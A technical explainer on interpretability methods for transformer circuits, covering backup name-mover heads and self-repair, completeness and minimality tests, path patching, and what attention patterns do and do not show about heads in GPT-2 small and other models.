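The OR edges into a component nearly always came from heads of a single class in the hand-made circuit, such as several Induction Heads feeding the same S-Inhibition Head. AND edges usually came from different classes, such as a Duplicate Token Head and a Previous Token Head feeding one Induction Head. This suggests looking for a disputed head's substitutes among heads that seem to have the same function.

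Redundancy may also explain some of the variation between repeated searches. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs differed on more edges when the search used noising alone than when it used both directions, by about 22 edges for ACDC and about 90 for EdgePruning. The researchers acknowledge that the circuits found using both directions were not significantly more faithful. This fits their account of OR gates, in which faithfulness requires only one of the redundant inputs.

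### The backup heads

The best-known case of a misleading knockout comes from the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads to check whether they had missed any others. They expected the logit difference to fall sharply, but it fell by only 5%.

They then measured every head's direct effect again in the damaged model. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors, and the eight Backup Name Movers are the ones that passed the 2% cut-off in this measurement. Some of the compensation also came from the two Negative Name Movers, which suppressed the answer less than before. One of them, head 10.7, even began to support it.

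The eight backup heads differ in the intact model. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours the repeated name, and 9.7 attends to that name's second occurrence and lowers its score. The knockout cannot have changed what 9.0 and 9.7 write, because they are in the same layer as two of the removed Name Movers (9.6 and 9.9) and one layer before the third (10.0). Their measured effects can have changed only through later processing, such as the MLP layers.

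Neither of the disputed heads, 9.2 and 11.11, is among the eight, so neither made a direct contribution above the cut-off once the Name Movers were knocked out. They are therefore unlikely to be important substitutes for the Name Movers, but they could still act through other heads or substitute for another class of heads.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. The comparison explains why knocking out a single head misses the heads that normally perform the task. It fails for the backup, because both inputs of an OR gate are active at once, whereas a backup is inactive while the main head is working. Suppose head A outputs u, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A later head B outputs ReLU(u − A), and the result is A + B. On the clean prompt, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

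- Removing A causes B to rise to 1, and the result stays at 1.
- Removing B changes nothing, because B was already at 0.
- Denoising A in the corrupted run raises the result to 1.
- Denoising B does nothing, because B's clean output is 0.
- Removing both A and B takes the result to 0.

No experiment on B alone, in either direction, detects it, because its effect shows up only once A is removed. ACDC would also miss B, since Conmy and colleagues had the search test connections from later layers first. It would test B while A was still in place, discard B, and then keep A, which is indispensable once B is gone. A hand analysis that includes backups will therefore tend to list heads that ACDC leaves out, and both results can be correct for what was measured. Real backup heads are seldom as clear-cut as B, since some of those in GPT-2 small already help a little in the intact model.

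### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, which was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for the effect, although it may have contributed in GPT-2 small.

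McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced a whole layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts and recorded the change in the score of the model's top answer, which is the layer's total effect. They also computed each layer's direct effect by passing its output straight to the final matrix. Removing a layer deletes its direct contribution and should also disturb later layers, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers.

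Two effects compensated for the removal of an attention layer. First, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before. In one example, layer 20 compensated for the removal of layer 18. Second, late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted this answer was gone. Around the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the compensation there came from the MLP layers.

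These two causes have different implications for a disputed component. If a later component takes over the removed one's function, the knockout understates what the removed component contributes in the intact model. But suppose an earlier component adds 1.0 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3. Nothing has replaced the earlier component, and 0.3 is its correct net contribution. A small knockout effect alongside a large direct effect suggests one of these two causes, and the experimenter has to check which later components changed to tell them apart.

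Removing whole layers is too coarse a test for disputes about single heads. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads and measured the effects on ordinary text instead of a single task, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

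Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was seldom complete on average, and it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated and gave the correct answer a higher score without the head. Averaging a knockout's effect over many prompts can therefore hide large effects in opposite directions.

Some of the repair did not come from any other head or MLP layer. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S proportional to the stream's size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the logit as

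(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the result is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss. The distortion is smaller for a logit difference because the rescaled quantity is smaller. In the IOI task the logit difference is 3.56, and 2% of that is 0.07. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism contributes roughly 30%, but they describe that figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the repair, and they caution against treating it as precise.

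Some repair also came from individual neurons in the last MLP layer. In one 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of a removed head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. In the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest. So an experimenter can't always identify a component's substitute once and then remove the same pair on every prompt.

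Rushing and Nanda think that most circuit analyses remain valid despite self-repair. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important component will usually stand out even when repair hides most of its effect. They make an exception for borderline components, which uneven repair could push into or out of a circuit. Disputed components are often borderline, so this exception probably applies to many of them.

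### Testing a circuit by removing parts of it

Wang and colleagues designed their completeness and minimality criteria to account for redundancy. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and C \ K the circuit without the components in K. Let F(S) be the average logit difference when everything outside a set of components S is knocked out. Faithfulness requires only that F(C) be close to F(M).

A circuit C is complete if the incompleteness score |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR gate, and a researcher has found only C₁. C₁ is perfectly faithful. But when K is all of C₁, the researcher's circuit is empty while the model still performs the task through C₂, and the large gap between their scores shows that the circuit is incomplete.

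Minimality requires that for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C such that removing v after K has a large effect, meaning that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. In the example, removing part of C₁ has no effect while C₂ is intact, but it destroys the behaviour once C₂ has been removed (K = C₂).

The IOI results show why faithfulness alone cannot settle a dispute about a backup head. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that had no Backup or Negative Name Movers and only two heads each from the Induction and Duplicate Token classes. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away (the 87% faithfulness reported earlier). By that measure, the extra heads make the circuit worse. But when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the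 circuits and the model, the simpler circuit lost much more performance than the model did, while the full circuit did not.

Neither circuit passed the hardest test, the greedy search that found the gap of 3.09 in the full circuit. The search built K one head at a time, choosing each from a small random sample. One of its sets combined heads 10.7, 5.5, 2.2 and 4.11, which come from three classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing. Completeness scores show that a circuit lacks something, but they don't identify what. To test whether a disputed head is responsible for the gap, an experimenter could add it to C and see whether the score for the same K falls.

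### Choosing what else to remove

Minimality is much easier to satisfy than completeness, because it needs only one set K that makes the component matter, while a single counterexample is enough to fail completeness. A more thorough search therefore makes any component look more necessary and any circuit look less complete. For each head in a 26-head circuit, K can be any of about 33.6 million subsets of the other 25 heads.

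Every head in the IOI circuit passed the 1% threshold, but by very different margins.

| Head v | Other heads removed (K) | Logit difference before removing v | After removing v | Change as a share of 3.56 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 | 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
| 10.7 | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 5.8 | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.83 | 7% |
| 9.6 | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
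| 9.0 | All name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

The result is strong for the disputed head 10.7. Removing it when the other negative head is already gone raises the logit difference by 0.94, and that other head is the obvious choice for K. Head 9.0 passes because of a change of 0.04 in a circuit that has already lost most of its ability to do the task. Head 9.6, a Name Mover, passes even though removing it improves the score, because the criterion ignores the sign of the change. That result supports the claim that the head has an effect, but not that it helps.

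Wang and colleagues usually took K to be the rest of the head's own class, but chose a different K when that gave too small a result. Head 5.8, for example, is an Induction Head, but its K consists of the two negative heads. Each such choice gives an idle head another chance to pass by luck. Suppose that removing an idle head changes the measured logit difference only through sampling noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the model's score. With one K, the change exceeds 1% about 5% of the time. With 20 independent choices of K, the chance that at least one change exceeds 1% is about 61%. Real choices share prompts and heads, so they are not independent, and the chance is lower than 61% but still higher than with one K.

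More prompts would reduce the noise, but the result would still be hard to interpret, because some choices of K may damage the model so badly that a component with no normal part in the task begins to affect the result. That effect would be real and repeatable, but only in the damaged model.

An experimenter can guard against both problems by choosing K in advance, for a stated reason, and measuring the effect on fresh prompts. If the claim is that a disputed head substitutes for the Name Movers, K should be the Name Movers. Suppose removing the disputed head lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.50 in the intact model, but from 3.38 to 2.80 after the Name Movers are removed. The head's effect has grown from 0.06 to 0.58, which is good evidence that it substitutes for them. If the experimenter finds K by searching, a fair comparison requires an equally thorough search for heads outside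 the circuit. Wang and colleagues' minimality scores don't provide this comparison because they cover only heads inside the circuit.

### Activations that no input produces

A more general objection to every experiment in this section is that a knockout can give a model a combination of internal activations that no text would produce and that training has not prepared it for. An apparent loss of function might then be damage caused by later layers receiving this strange input, and an apparent repair might be an accident.

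The scaling effect shows that this concern is justified. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were compensating for lost heads by design, then found that part of the compensation was a by-product of normalisation. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, they measured the scaling factor on the tokens where the head contributed most. It fell on 91% of those tokens when they resampled the head's output, on 99% when they used its average, and on all of them when they set it to zero. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though that head had been contributing positively to it. Only the normalisation comes after the last layer's heads in this model, so no other component could have compensated.

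Resample ablation is meant to reduce this problem but does not remove it. Each activation comes from a real input, but a head's output on one sentence may never occur alongside the rest of the model's activations on another. Joint knockouts make the mismatch worse. The IOI circuit contains 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position, so testing it in isolation means replacing the other 98.9%.

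Rushing and Nanda suggest some partial remedies: avoiding zero ablation, patching single paths instead of whole components, and holding the scaling factor at its original value during the knockout. Holding the factor fixed creates another unnatural state, since it no longer matches the stream, but comparing the result with an ordinary knockout still shows how much of the repair came from rescaling.

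The strongest reply to the objection is Rushing and Nanda's report that, on more varied text, some Backup Name Movers copy names in the intact model. This ability is therefore not an artefact of removing the Name Movers, even if the size of the 5% figure partly is. In a further experiment, feeding the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers normally receive made them copy names too. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, which the Name Movers usually remove after acting on it.

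The same approach could help with other disputed heads. A supposed backup head may perform the primary heads' function on some ordinary prompts where those heads are nearly inactive. Knocking out the disputed head on those prompts would test its contribution without first disabling anything else.

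## Path patching: removing one connection at a time

A knockout changes what every later part of the model receives from a component, so it measures the component's total effect. That total can be zero even when the component has large effects along separate routes, because those effects can cancel out. Path patching changes the component's output along one route and leaves the other routes unchanged.

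Suppose one component outputs a number a. A later component computes b = ReLU(2 − 2a), and the model outputs y = 2a + b. On the clean prompt a is 1, so b = 0 and y = 2. On the corrupted prompt a is 0, so b = 2 and y is again 2.

| Where the corrupted value of a goes | 2a | b | y | Change in y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere (clean run) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Everywhere (node knockout) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
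| Along the direct path only | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Along the path through b only | 2 | 2 | 4 | +2 |

Knocking out node a would show no effect, although both of its paths matter. Denoising a would also show no effect, since putting its clean value into the corrupted run leaves y at 2. Patching b changes y from 2 to 4. An experimenter who patched only whole components would therefore find b but miss a, which controls it.

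### The procedure

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of the IOI task. Each test needs a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt, a *sender* and one or more *receivers*. The sender is the head whose output the experimenter changes. A receiver is the query, key or value of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store all the activations.
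2. Run the clean prompt again. Give the sender its corrupted output and freeze every other head at its clean output, but let the MLP layers and layer normalisation recompute.
3. During this run, record the value that each receiver would take. All the other heads are frozen, so any change must have come from the sender without passing through another head.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with nothing frozen and the sender back at its clean output. Put the recorded values into the receivers and let everything after them recompute.
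5. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary clean run, and average over many pairs of prompts. Wang and colleagues used more than 200.

If the logit difference falls, the path was supporting the right answer. The change measures the sender's direct effect when the receiver is the final residual stream. If the receiver is instead a later head's query, the change measures only the part of the sender's indirect effect that passes through that query, whatever route it then takes to the output.

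Because the MLP layers recompute in step 2, a head can change an MLP layer's output, which then changes the logits. Wang and colleagues count this as part of the head's direct effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines path patching more narrowly, as replacing the value on a single edge. If the graph has MLP layers as nodes, the edge from the head to the logits excludes any effect that passes through them. Two analysts can therefore correctly report different direct effects for the same head. Running the test once with the MLP layers recomputing and once with them frozen shows how much they contribute.

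The survey also describes ACDC as path patching applied to one edge after another. However, a single path patch starts from the intact model, while ACDC tests later edges in a model that its search has already partly corrupted. A disputed connection can therefore matter in one setting and not in the other.

### Testing a whole set of paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised the method. Wang and colleagues corrupted one connection and looked for a change in the output. In the general version, the experimenter lists all the paths thought to matter and corrupts every other path at once. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. Each path runs from input to output and can pass through any kind of component.

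To corrupt one path without touching the others, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the graph as a tree, making a separate copy of any component whose output goes to more than one place. For example, a network of two layers with residual connections computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each path, so the tree version has four inputs that the experimenter can set separately:

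f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the claim that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output, the experimenter gives x₃ the corrupted value and leaves the other three clean.

The *average unexplained effect* of a hypothesis is the average distance between the patched output and the original one. The *proportion explained* is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the average distance when every path is corrupted. If the two distances are 0.3 and 0.8, the hypothesis explains 62.5%. Errors on different prompts can cancel out in an average logit difference, but not here, because the distance is never negative.

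Effects that cancel within a single prompt are a harder case. In the example at the start of this section, corrupting both of a's paths leaves y at 2, so the hypothesis that neither path matters has no unexplained effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues defend this result, arguing that if two paths cancel on all the prompts under study, an explanation of the model's behaviour on those prompts can leave both out. For example, one path might exist only to erase information that the other carries.

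That is reasonable for a claim about a fixed set of prompts, but the cancellation may not hold on other prompts. In the example, it holds only while a is at most 1. If a is 2, b stays at 0 and y rises to 4. An analyst therefore has good reason to include a if the circuit is meant to predict behaviour on new prompts, and to leave it out if the goal is the shortest account of the old ones.

The choice between noising and denoising also affects which paths a test finds. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that in an imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, an experimenter can recover the answer by restoring only the path from "Nobel" to the attention head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron that combines the two words. But an experimenter who corrupts everything else must also leave a third path clean, from the head to the neuron, because the neuron needs the head's output. A connection may therefore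 be missing from a denoising result only because it lies downstream of one that the experimenter restored.

### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues built most of their IOI circuit by repeating path patching. They started with the final residual stream as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. The heads with large effects became the receivers in the next round.

| Receiver | Position of the sender | Heads that support the answer by this path | Heads that oppose it |
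| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final residual stream | Last word | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Queries of the Name Movers | Last word | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | |
| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | Second occurrence of the repeated name | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | |
| Keys of the S-Inhibition Heads | Second occurrence of the repeated name | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | 0.1, 3.0 |
| Keys of the Induction Heads | Token after the first occurrence | 2.2, 4.11 | |

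They found no significant effects on the queries of the S-Inhibition Heads or the Induction Heads.

The second round covered only the Name Movers' queries. Wang and colleagues skipped the values because these heads seemed simply to copy the tokens they attend to. They skipped the keys because the correct name comes early in the sentence, before the model has much information about the task. Both reasons are plausible, but they did not measure the effects through keys or values, so the hand analysis provides no evidence against a head that a search finds acting through either one.

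Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are a real case of the opposing effects in the toy example. They help the model through the S-Inhibition Heads' values and hurt it through the same heads' keys, so knocking out either 0.1 or 3.0 would show only its net effect.

Path patching showed that the S-Inhibition Heads affect the Name Movers' queries, but it didn't show what information they pass on. To find out, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-Inhibition Heads' whole outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Changing the repeated name but keeping its positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the name but reversing the information about its first position lowered it to −0.99, so position matters more than the name itself. They used ordinary patching because the later name-moving heads respond to the earlier ones, and path patching would have ignored those interactions.

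### Placing a disputed head

The same steps can show where a disputed head fits in the circuit. The experimenter makes the head the sender and tests its path to the logits, then its paths to the queries, keys and values of every later-layer component agreed to be in the circuit.

For head 11.11, which ACDC found only at a low threshold, a single test is enough. The head is in the last layer, so no other head can pass its output on, and only its output at the last word can affect the answer. Its entire effect is therefore direct in Wang and colleagues' sense, and path patching gives the same result as an ordinary knockout with resampled values. Their first round of path patching included this head, but it was not among the five with large effects on the logit difference. ACDC found it using KL divergence, so repeating the test with that metric would show whether the head mainly affects words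 other than the two names.

Head 9.2 has more possible routes. It cannot feed Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9, which are in the same layer, but it can feed the nine heads of the hand-made circuit in layers 10 and 11. Each of those heads can receive input through its queries, keys or values, which gives 27 receivers, and the final residual stream is the 28th. One run of step 2 can record all the receivers, so each pair of prompts needs 3 runs plus 1 for each receiver, or 31 in total. With 200 pairs, that is 6,200 runs. Testing each of the 32,923 edges in ACDC's finer graph on 50 prompts would take about 1.6 million.

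Each result would suggest a different place for the head.

- A strong direct path and nothing else would put 9.2 alongside the Name Movers or the Negative Name Movers, depending on the sign.
- A strong path to the queries of 10.0 would make it similar to an S-Inhibition Head.
- If a knockout of 9.2 has a clear effect but all 28 paths are weak, its influence may run through the 15 other heads in layers 10 and 11, or be spread thinly over many paths. Patching its paths to all 15 at once would test the first possibility.

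The experimenter should also make head 9.2 the receiver. If it has a direct path to the logits, it might be responding to the repetition of a name, as the Name Movers do, or only to which names are in the sentence. Patching the path from the S-Inhibition Heads to its queries would help distinguish these two possibilities.

Path patching requires a rule for what counts as a strong path. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) uses an automatic one. A sender passes if the size of its effect exceeds the size of the average effect by more than K standard deviations, where K is between 1 and 2.5, with a stricter limit for early layers. At least one effect must also exceed a fixed minimum. For example, if the average effect is zero and the standard deviation is 0.02, a sender with an effect of 0.025 passes when K is 1 and fails when K is 1.5. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the automatic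 procedure returned a circuit of 21 heads, five fewer than the hand analysis.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes the same problem with Gemma-2-2B. The rule for cutting off the ranked list of heads selected 33 for one circuit, which did not perform well enough. Adding heads one at a time brought the circuit to 90% of the model's accuracy at 41 heads. A dispute over any of the eight added heads would largely be about where to set the cut-off.

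### Refining an account of induction

Researchers can agree on which heads are in a circuit and still be wrong about how those heads connect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed this for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. They studied a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. Based on attention patterns, head 0.0 appeared to attend to the previous token, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 appeared to perform induction.

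The experiments used the first 300 tokens of 100,000 held-out web texts. The metric was the change in loss, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual next token. When all the paths through 1.5 and 1.6 carried information from another random text, the loss changed by 0.702 per token on average. A hypothesis that changes the loss by this much explains 0%, and one that leaves the loss unchanged on every token explains 100%.

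Suppose that A came before B early in the text, and A has just appeared again. In the simplest account of induction, an induction head's query depends only on the second A, its key at B only on what head 0.0 copied there from A, and its value at B only on B itself. Tested separately, these claims explained 48.7%, 53.3% and 64.1%. Together they explained just 28.2%, so the researchers revised the account three times.

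| Paths that the hypothesis treats as important | Proportion explained |
| --- | --- |
| Simplest account | 28.2% |
| Also paths on which a first-layer head passes on the same token | 48.6% |
| Also paths from a few earlier tokens to the queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Also paths from each token to head 1.5's key at that token's position | 73.5% |

Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, and so pass on a transformed copy of the token there. The first revision allowed for this, which raised the score to 72.6% for the query and 86.2% for the value. The score for the key rose only to 55.8%, which suggested that the key uses tokens from further back. Head 0.6 does attend to several recent tokens, and the second revision used a window of three tokens.

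For the third, the researchers looked at which tokens the hypothesis got wrong. The patched model often did worse on names that had appeared before, such as "Newport". They concluded that head 1.5 also does something simpler, which they call parroting: it raises the scores of earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, whatever came before them. The paper's figures support this. The previous hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46% on less common tokens that had already appeared in the text.

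Some of the improvement is to be expected, because each revision left fewer paths to corrupt. More than a quarter of the effect also remained unexplained. Even so, the experiments show how a sound hand analysis can omit real components. The simplest account has one first-layer head in it. A search that returned head 0.6 as well would have appeared to make a mistake, but the second revision suggests that it would have been right. (The added paths run through several heads, so the result is not specific to 0.6.)

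### What the results depend on

The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much when patching a path as when patching a whole component. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-" with different numbers for N, and the model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, and doing the same for head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. When they instead used activations from a prompt with another number, the rates were 88.0% for head 5.6 and 88.3% for head 6.1. The researchers suggest that these heads help the model detect that a number has just appeared in the prompt. If so, the heads belong in a circuit for producing numbers but not in one for choosing which number to produce.

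A second problem is that the effects of separate paths don't always add up to the total effect. They did in the toy example, where −2 and +2 gave 0, because y was a sum. Suppose instead that y = a × m and m = a, with a equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the direct path, the path through m, or both lowers y from 1 to 0. Each path appears to account for the whole effect, so the effect can't be divided into direct and indirect shares.

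Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this is a general feature of transformers. The residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers combine the component's output with what went around it. If Y(i, j) is the output when the surrounding model has input i and the component has its activation from input j, the total effect splits into three parts:

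- the pure indirect effect, Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
- the pure direct effect, Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
- the interaction, Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted).

An indirect effect passes through the component being patched, and a direct effect bypasses it. In the product example, with m as the component, the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both 0 and the interaction is 1. Denoising measures only the pure indirect effect, while noising measures that effect plus the interaction.

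The interaction tends to be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task by noising and then by denoising. The rank correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it had three new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 on this task. A small change to the prompt makes path effects easier to add and compare, but it also reveals fewer of the components involved.

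Freezing can also change the ranking, because it stops later heads from compensating. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched heads while holding a sample of later heads at their clean values. Without freezing, the Backup Name Movers scored 0.74 on the IOI task and the Name Movers 0.14. With freezing, the backups scored 0.60 and the Name Movers 1.16. Wang and colleagues' procedure freezes the other heads only until it has recorded the receiver's new value. Compensation by other heads therefore can't affect a test of a path to the logits, but it can affect a test of a path to the Name Movers' queries, because the backups recompute in the final run.

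The number of complete paths also grows exponentially with depth. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all. That makes 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths before counting MLP layers, token positions or the separate inputs of each head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reduce the computation needed to test one set of paths by using the same corrupted prompt for all paths outside the set, which lets the software compute shared parts once. Testing every possible set is infeasible, and Miller and colleagues excluded tests on the full tree from their comparison because they are often intractable. Settling a dispute about one component seldom requires such tests, since testing the connections into and out of that component is usually enough.

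A high score for a set of paths, like a high faithfulness score for a circuit, shows that the set is sufficient but not that it is complete. On Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' task with numbers, paths through 8 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads explained 98.0% of the effect. That leaves little for the other 136 heads to explain, but it does not rule out that some of them contribute.

### The cost of larger searches

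Tools from 2025 and 2026 reduce the computation needed to apply path patching to a whole model, though most lose some accuracy. Andersen and colleagues first discard heads whose weights and activations suggest they are irrelevant (56% of heads on average), then run path patching on the rest. This cut the computation by 60% to 93% in four models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The faster method missed some of the heads that full path patching had found. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it recovered 18 of 21, and the circuit's performance fell from 97% to 82%. In GPT-2 large, it recovered only 92 of 193. Neither version includes MLP layers. A head's absence from a circuit found by the faster method is weak evidence against that head, since the first stage may have discarded it before any patching took place. An experimenter who knows which head is in dispute can put it back before the second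 stage.

*PAHQ* (2025) keeps ACDC's edge-by-edge search but does most of the arithmetic at lower precision. On GPT-2, this reduced the running time by about 80%.

Gradient methods are faster still, but their accuracy is uneven. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, first tried edge attribution patching and similar approximations, but did not find reasonably faithful circuits with them. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components exactly and use the errors to correct the estimates for the rest. This lowered the average error on single prompts by 17% to 26% in a model with 9 billion parameters, and took the same time as using all the exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. The method also worked in a model with 32 billion parameters, but it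 corrects estimates for whole components, not for paths.

Exact patching still takes a lot of computation in the largest of these models. The entity-tracking researchers used Gemma-2-2B to check whether their findings generalised, because patching Llama-3.1-70B took too much.

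## Attention patterns and outputs: what the component does

Path patching can show that a disputed head affects the answer through a particular connection, but not what the head does there. To learn this, researchers usually start with the head's attention pattern, which they can read off a single run of the model. Wang and colleagues found that at the last word of IOI prompts, the Name Movers put an average weight of 0.59 on the name that appears only once (Mary in the usual example). The S-Inhibition Heads put an average of 0.51 on the second occurrence of the repeated name (John).

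Patterns like these suggest what a head does but don't establish it. A head's output is W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j, and the pattern shows only the weights A_ij. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a token for which W_O W_V x_j has length 0.1, and 0.1 on a token for which it has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the output, and the second contributes one of length 0.5.

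The vector x_j also contains information beyond the word at position *j*, because earlier heads have added to it. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second mention of John but pass on the position of the first, which earlier heads have already written into the vector at the second mention.

Two heads can even share a pattern and have opposite effects, as the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers do.

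Many heads put most of their attention weight on the first token when they are mostly idle, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the start token and rescales the other weights to sum to one. This makes patterns easier to compare, but it can also make a nearly idle head look focused. If a head puts 0.90 on the start token, 0.06 on Mary and 0.04 on everything else, rescaling raises Mary's share to 0.60. Reporting both the raw and rescaled weights is safer.

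An attention pattern is better evidence when the researcher has predicted it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of how models label a new sentence after seeing labelled examples, predicted that certain early heads would attend to the example labels. The heads did not, so the researchers dropped the hypothesis. They also tested heads outside their circuit one at a time and found 12 more with measurable effects in the model SmolLM3. Judging by attention patterns, four of these resembled the circuit's heads for reading labels, seven resembled its heads for reading the new sentence, and one was a sink. Comparing patterns is a quick way to propose where a disputed head fits in a circuit, but the head's output needs a separate test, as the Negative Name Movers show.

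### An older dispute about attention

Researchers had already argued over what attention can explain in a different kind of model, the recurrent network. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, most of which classified texts by taking a single attention-weighted average over the words. They replaced the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and a replacement set emphasised "was", but the network's prediction was 0.01 both times. They concluded that attention weights do not reliably show which words are responsible for a prediction.

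Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced the replacement weights, and that attention may offer one explanation even if others are possible. They also trained networks with uniform attention weights. On a set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the task hardly needed attention and could not settle the question. In another test, they gave the trained weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On hospital records of diabetes patients, this model scored 0.753 with the trained weights, 0.404 with uniform weights and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. On records of anaemia, however, the weights from the network trained to attend differently did as well as the original ones.

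*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that these classifiers mostly had one attention mechanism each, whereas a transformer has many. The results therefore do not transfer directly to a single head in GPT-2 small. The practice of checking a pattern against what happens when something in the model changes does carry over. Wang and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace as a reason for validating circuits.

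### Does the head write what it reads?

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that Name Movers copy whichever name they attend to. If so, the more a head attends to a name, the more its output should favor that name. For 500 prompts, they compared a head's attention to each name with the dot product of the head's output and that name's vector in the final matrix. The correlation was above 0.81.

A high correlation does not show how large the effect is, because a head that always wrote a hundredth as much would have the same correlation. This test therefore has to accompany a measurement of the head's effect on the answer. The dot product also leaves out the final layer normalisation, although Wang and colleagues report similar results from approximations that include it.

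They also computed a *copy score*, which isolates the head's values and output matrix from its attention:

1. Take the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply it by W_V and W_O, which gives what the head would write if it attended to that name alone.
3. Apply the final normalisation and the final matrix to get a score for every token.
4. Count how often the original name is among the five highest-scoring tokens.

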